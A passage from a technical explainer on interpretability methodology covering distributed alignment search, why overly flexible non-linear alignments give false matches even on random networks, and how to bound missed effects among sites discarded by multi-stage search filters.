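Under the second assumption, a vector identifies its input, so an unrestricted function can act as a lookup table. It looks up the variable's value for each input and, after the swap, returns a vector that leads to the predicted output, so the function itself performs the computation that the researcher hoped to find in the network.

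The experiments used invertible neural networks as the alignment. In the equality network, ordinary DAS did worse in deeper layers, but the non-linear version was nearly perfect in all three, so comparing layers with it no longer shows where the variable is. Even when the network's weights were random, the best IIA was above 80%.

Sutter and colleagues also tested Pythia language models with 31 to 410 million parameters on the indirect-object task. The non-linear alignments reached 100% in randomly initialised models of every size. The largest model began to learn the task around training step 3,000, but the most flexible alignment was nearly perfect at every step. Linear alignments came close to perfect only in the fully trained model.

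These scores come from held-out data, so using separate test pairs doesn't solve the problem, and the control on a random network is essential. The safeguards in HyperDAS are necessary for a similar reason, since the method adapts its intervention to each pair of prompts.

The theorem proves that a suitable function exists, but not that training can find it from limited data. One algorithm, which stores the first input and computes everything else later, stayed near 50% accuracy even with the non-linear alignment. Sutter and colleagues attribute this to the limited capacity of their alignment network. Limiting capacity can therefore prevent some false matches, but they know of no principled way to choose the limit.

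Linear alignments can have this problem too. Alpaca answers 85% of the prompts correctly, yet its best IIA was 0.90. Wu and colleagues suggest that some swaps put the network in a better state. Sutter and colleagues suggest that linear alignments with an IIA above the network's accuracy may have partly learned the task themselves.

### Sampling the discarded sites

Controls on the winning site can't reveal a better site that the search discarded. To check whether a gradient filter has missed a component with a large effect, Kramár and colleagues search the components that AtP* ranked too low to test, using the random-subset method they had tried as an alternative to attribution patching. A statistical test on the estimated effects gives an upper limit for the effect of any discarded component.

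If subsets with a component change the metric by 0.5 on average and those without it by 0.1, the component's estimated effect is 0.4. Every run provides information about all the components, so the researcher doesn't have to swap them one at a time. In one example, the upper limit revealed the largest missed effect fairly early. In another, where AtP* had missed nothing large, the limit kept falling with more runs.

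The estimate assumes roughly additive effects. In the residual stream, each subset should therefore stay within one layer, as in a block search.

Redundant copies also violate the assumption. In the OR example, where both copies must change, the estimated effect of one copy equals the probability that the subset includes the other. This is 0.02 if each subset contains 2% of the positions and 0.5 if it contains half of them. Larger subsets make copies easier to detect but disturb the network more. The method also swaps only full vectors, so it can miss a site where the effects of two variables cancel.

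For such sites, the researcher can run DAS at a random sample of what the search discarded. Suppose none of $r$ sampled sites works. If a fraction $f$ of all the discarded sites did work, the chance of this result would be about $(1-f)^r$. Setting it to 5% gives

$$f \approx \frac{-\ln 0.05}{r} \approx \frac{3}{r}$$

This is the rule of three. At 95% confidence, at most about $3/r$ of the discarded sites work.

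The 60-token Gemma prompt has 1,560 combinations of layer and position. Suppose the researcher tested 50 of these sites and discarded the other 1,510. If a random 60 of the discarded sites all fail, at most about 5% of the discarded sites work, which could still be 75 sites. If 300 all fail, the limit is 1%, or 15 sites. Fitting 60 sites at 59 seconds each takes about an hour for one subspace size and one variable, or almost ten hours for all ten sizes.

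With this rule, a researcher can rule out that the filter discarded many good sites, but not that it discarded a single important one. If exactly one of the 1,510 sites works, a sample of 300 has a 20% chance of including it. For a 95% chance, the researcher would have to test 1,435 sites, which is nearly the whole search that the filter was meant to avoid.

The calculation also assumes that a fit always succeeds at a good site. If one fit in five gets stuck, the limit rises to about $3.75/r$. If one of the sampled sites works, it needs its own test on new pairs, because it was also selected by a search, though a smaller one.

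### Losses over several stages

Many searches combine several shortcuts. A researcher might choose token positions with a rule, rank the remaining sites by gradient, and then use full-vector swaps to decide where to run DAS. If each stage keeps the right site 90% of the time, given that the earlier stages kept it, the chance that it survives all three is

$$0.9 \times 0.9 \times 0.9 = 0.729$$

The search loses the site 27% of the time, although each stage looks reliable. For the search to keep the site 90% of the time, each stage would have to keep it about 96.5% of the time.

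Researchers usually test each filter on all the sites, rather than only those that passed the earlier filters. Three filters that each keep 90% of the good sites in such a test could together keep as few as 70%, if they all discard different ones, or as many as 90%, if they all discard the same ones. Gradient scores and full-vector swaps probably discard some of the same good sites, because both can miss a site where two variables cancel. A position rule can discard good sites for unrelated reasons.

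A sample of discarded sites should therefore include some from every stage of filtering. If the first filter kept only the final token, and the researcher samples only sites that failed the last filter, every sampled site will be at the final token, and failed fits there cannot show whether the variable was at another position.
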